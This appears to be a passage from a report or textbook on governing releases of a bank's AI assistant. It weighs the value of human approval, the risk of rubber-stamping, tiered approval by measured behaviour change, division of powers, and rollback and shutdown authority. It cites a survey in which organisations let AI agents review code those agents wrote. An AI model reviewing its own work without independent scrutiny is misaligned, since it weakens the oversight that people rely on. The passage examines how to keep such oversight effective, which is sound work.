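The bank can estimate whether the harm prevented is worth the delay. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a version is bad after it has passed the gate. If an approver catches a share $r$ of the bad versions and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the good ones, approval is worth

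$$\pi\, r\, C_{\text{pass}} - (1-\pi)\, f\, C_{\text{block}}$$

per version, minus the approver's time. In the earlier examples, a new model version that passed still had about a 12% chance of being bad, while only two of the 933 everyday builds that passed were bad. Suppose the approver catches a quarter of the bad versions and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones.

| Change that passed the gate | Harm prevented, per version | Cost of wrong refusals, per version | Net value before the approver's time |
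|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | $4,500 | $440 | $4,060 |
| Everyday build | $80 | $500 | −$420 |

For everyday builds, even an approver who caught every bad version would prevent only about $320 of harm per build, less than the $500 lost to wrong refusals. For a new model version, approval is worth having even if the approver misses most faults. These figures depend on guesses about the approver, but moderate errors in those guesses wouldn't reverse the result, because a new model version is much more likely to be bad than an everyday build.

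The premise most likely to fail is that the approver will refuse bad versions. An approver who accepts all 933 everyday builds without reading anything will be right 99.8% of the time, and will not learn of the two mistakes until customers complain. This rubber-stamping is the same process as alert fatigue. It does more harm than having no approver if other people are less careful because they think someone has checked.

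Some companies already get a second opinion on code changes, but it provides little independent scrutiny. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for such reviews. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. An approver who doesn't understand a change can still ask good questions about its test results, but can't judge whether the tests fit the change.

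The bank can make rubber-stamping less likely by asking approvers for fewer decisions and requiring them to do something specific, such as reading 20 conversations and recording the worst one. It can also occasionally submit a version with a known fault, which a later stage of the pipeline blocks from going live. An approver who approves several of these versions isn't adding protection. The share that approvers catch gives the bank a measured value of $r$ to replace the guess.

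Somebody must answer for a release, but that doesn't require a person to approve every version. The person who decided that passing the gate is enough for a certain kind of change can answer for the releases that follow. Similarly, under the FDA's plans, the maker remains responsible for every update even though the regulator doesn't approve each one. Requiring a signature on every release may weaken responsibility, because the manager who designed a poor process can blame the engineer who signed.

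### Matching authority to risk at the bank

Neither argument holds for every change, so the bank can base the level of approval on what is changing and how much harm the change could do. The share of test cases in which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, $D$, is a better measure of a change's effect than the size of the edit.

| Change that has passed the gate | Who must approve it |
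|---|---|
| Edit to wording or policy documents, with $D$ of at most 3% | Nobody, but the release starts as a canary with automatic rollback |
| Edit with $D$ above 3%, or any change to the tools | An engineer from another team, who reads the cases that differ |
| New model version from the provider | A manager from the risk function, after a shadow test and a canary release |
| New power, such as transferring money or assessing loans | The executive committee approves the use, its tests and its thresholds, and the risk manager then approves the first release |

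The pipeline should assign the level from the files that changed and the measured $D$. A developer can ask for a stricter level but not a looser one. Since $D$ doesn't register a wrong fee in an otherwise normal answer, whoever maintains the fee schedule must also confirm any new figure before it enters the policy documents.

The five powers can then go to different people. The development team writes most of the test cases, and the risk function adds others that the team can't see. The risk function proposes the thresholds and the executive committee approves them, so that someone affected by delay and someone affected by harm both have to agree. The platform team runs the gate but can't change its rules. The duty risk manager decides on overrides, as with the joint-account leak. The product head is accountable for the assistant, including the versions that went live without anyone's approval.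 The product head can also refuse any release, even one that passed the gate and that the risk manager approved.

Stopping the assistant needs much less agreement than releasing it. Any engineer on call should be able to return to the previous approved version without asking permission, because a mistaken rollback usually means only a few hours on an older version. Turning the assistant off can do more harm, since customers may need it to freeze stolen cards. The bank should therefore name one person on each shift who can order a shutdown.

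If 60 of the year's 933 passing builds need a person's approval and each takes two hours, approvers spend 120 hours on them. Approving all 933 would take nearly 1,900 hours, more than a full-time job, and the approver would probably stop reading long before the end of the year. The bank can use some of the time saved to have someone from the risk function read the conversations from 20 randomly chosen automatic releases every three months. If several should have gone to a person, the executive committee lowers the 3% limit.
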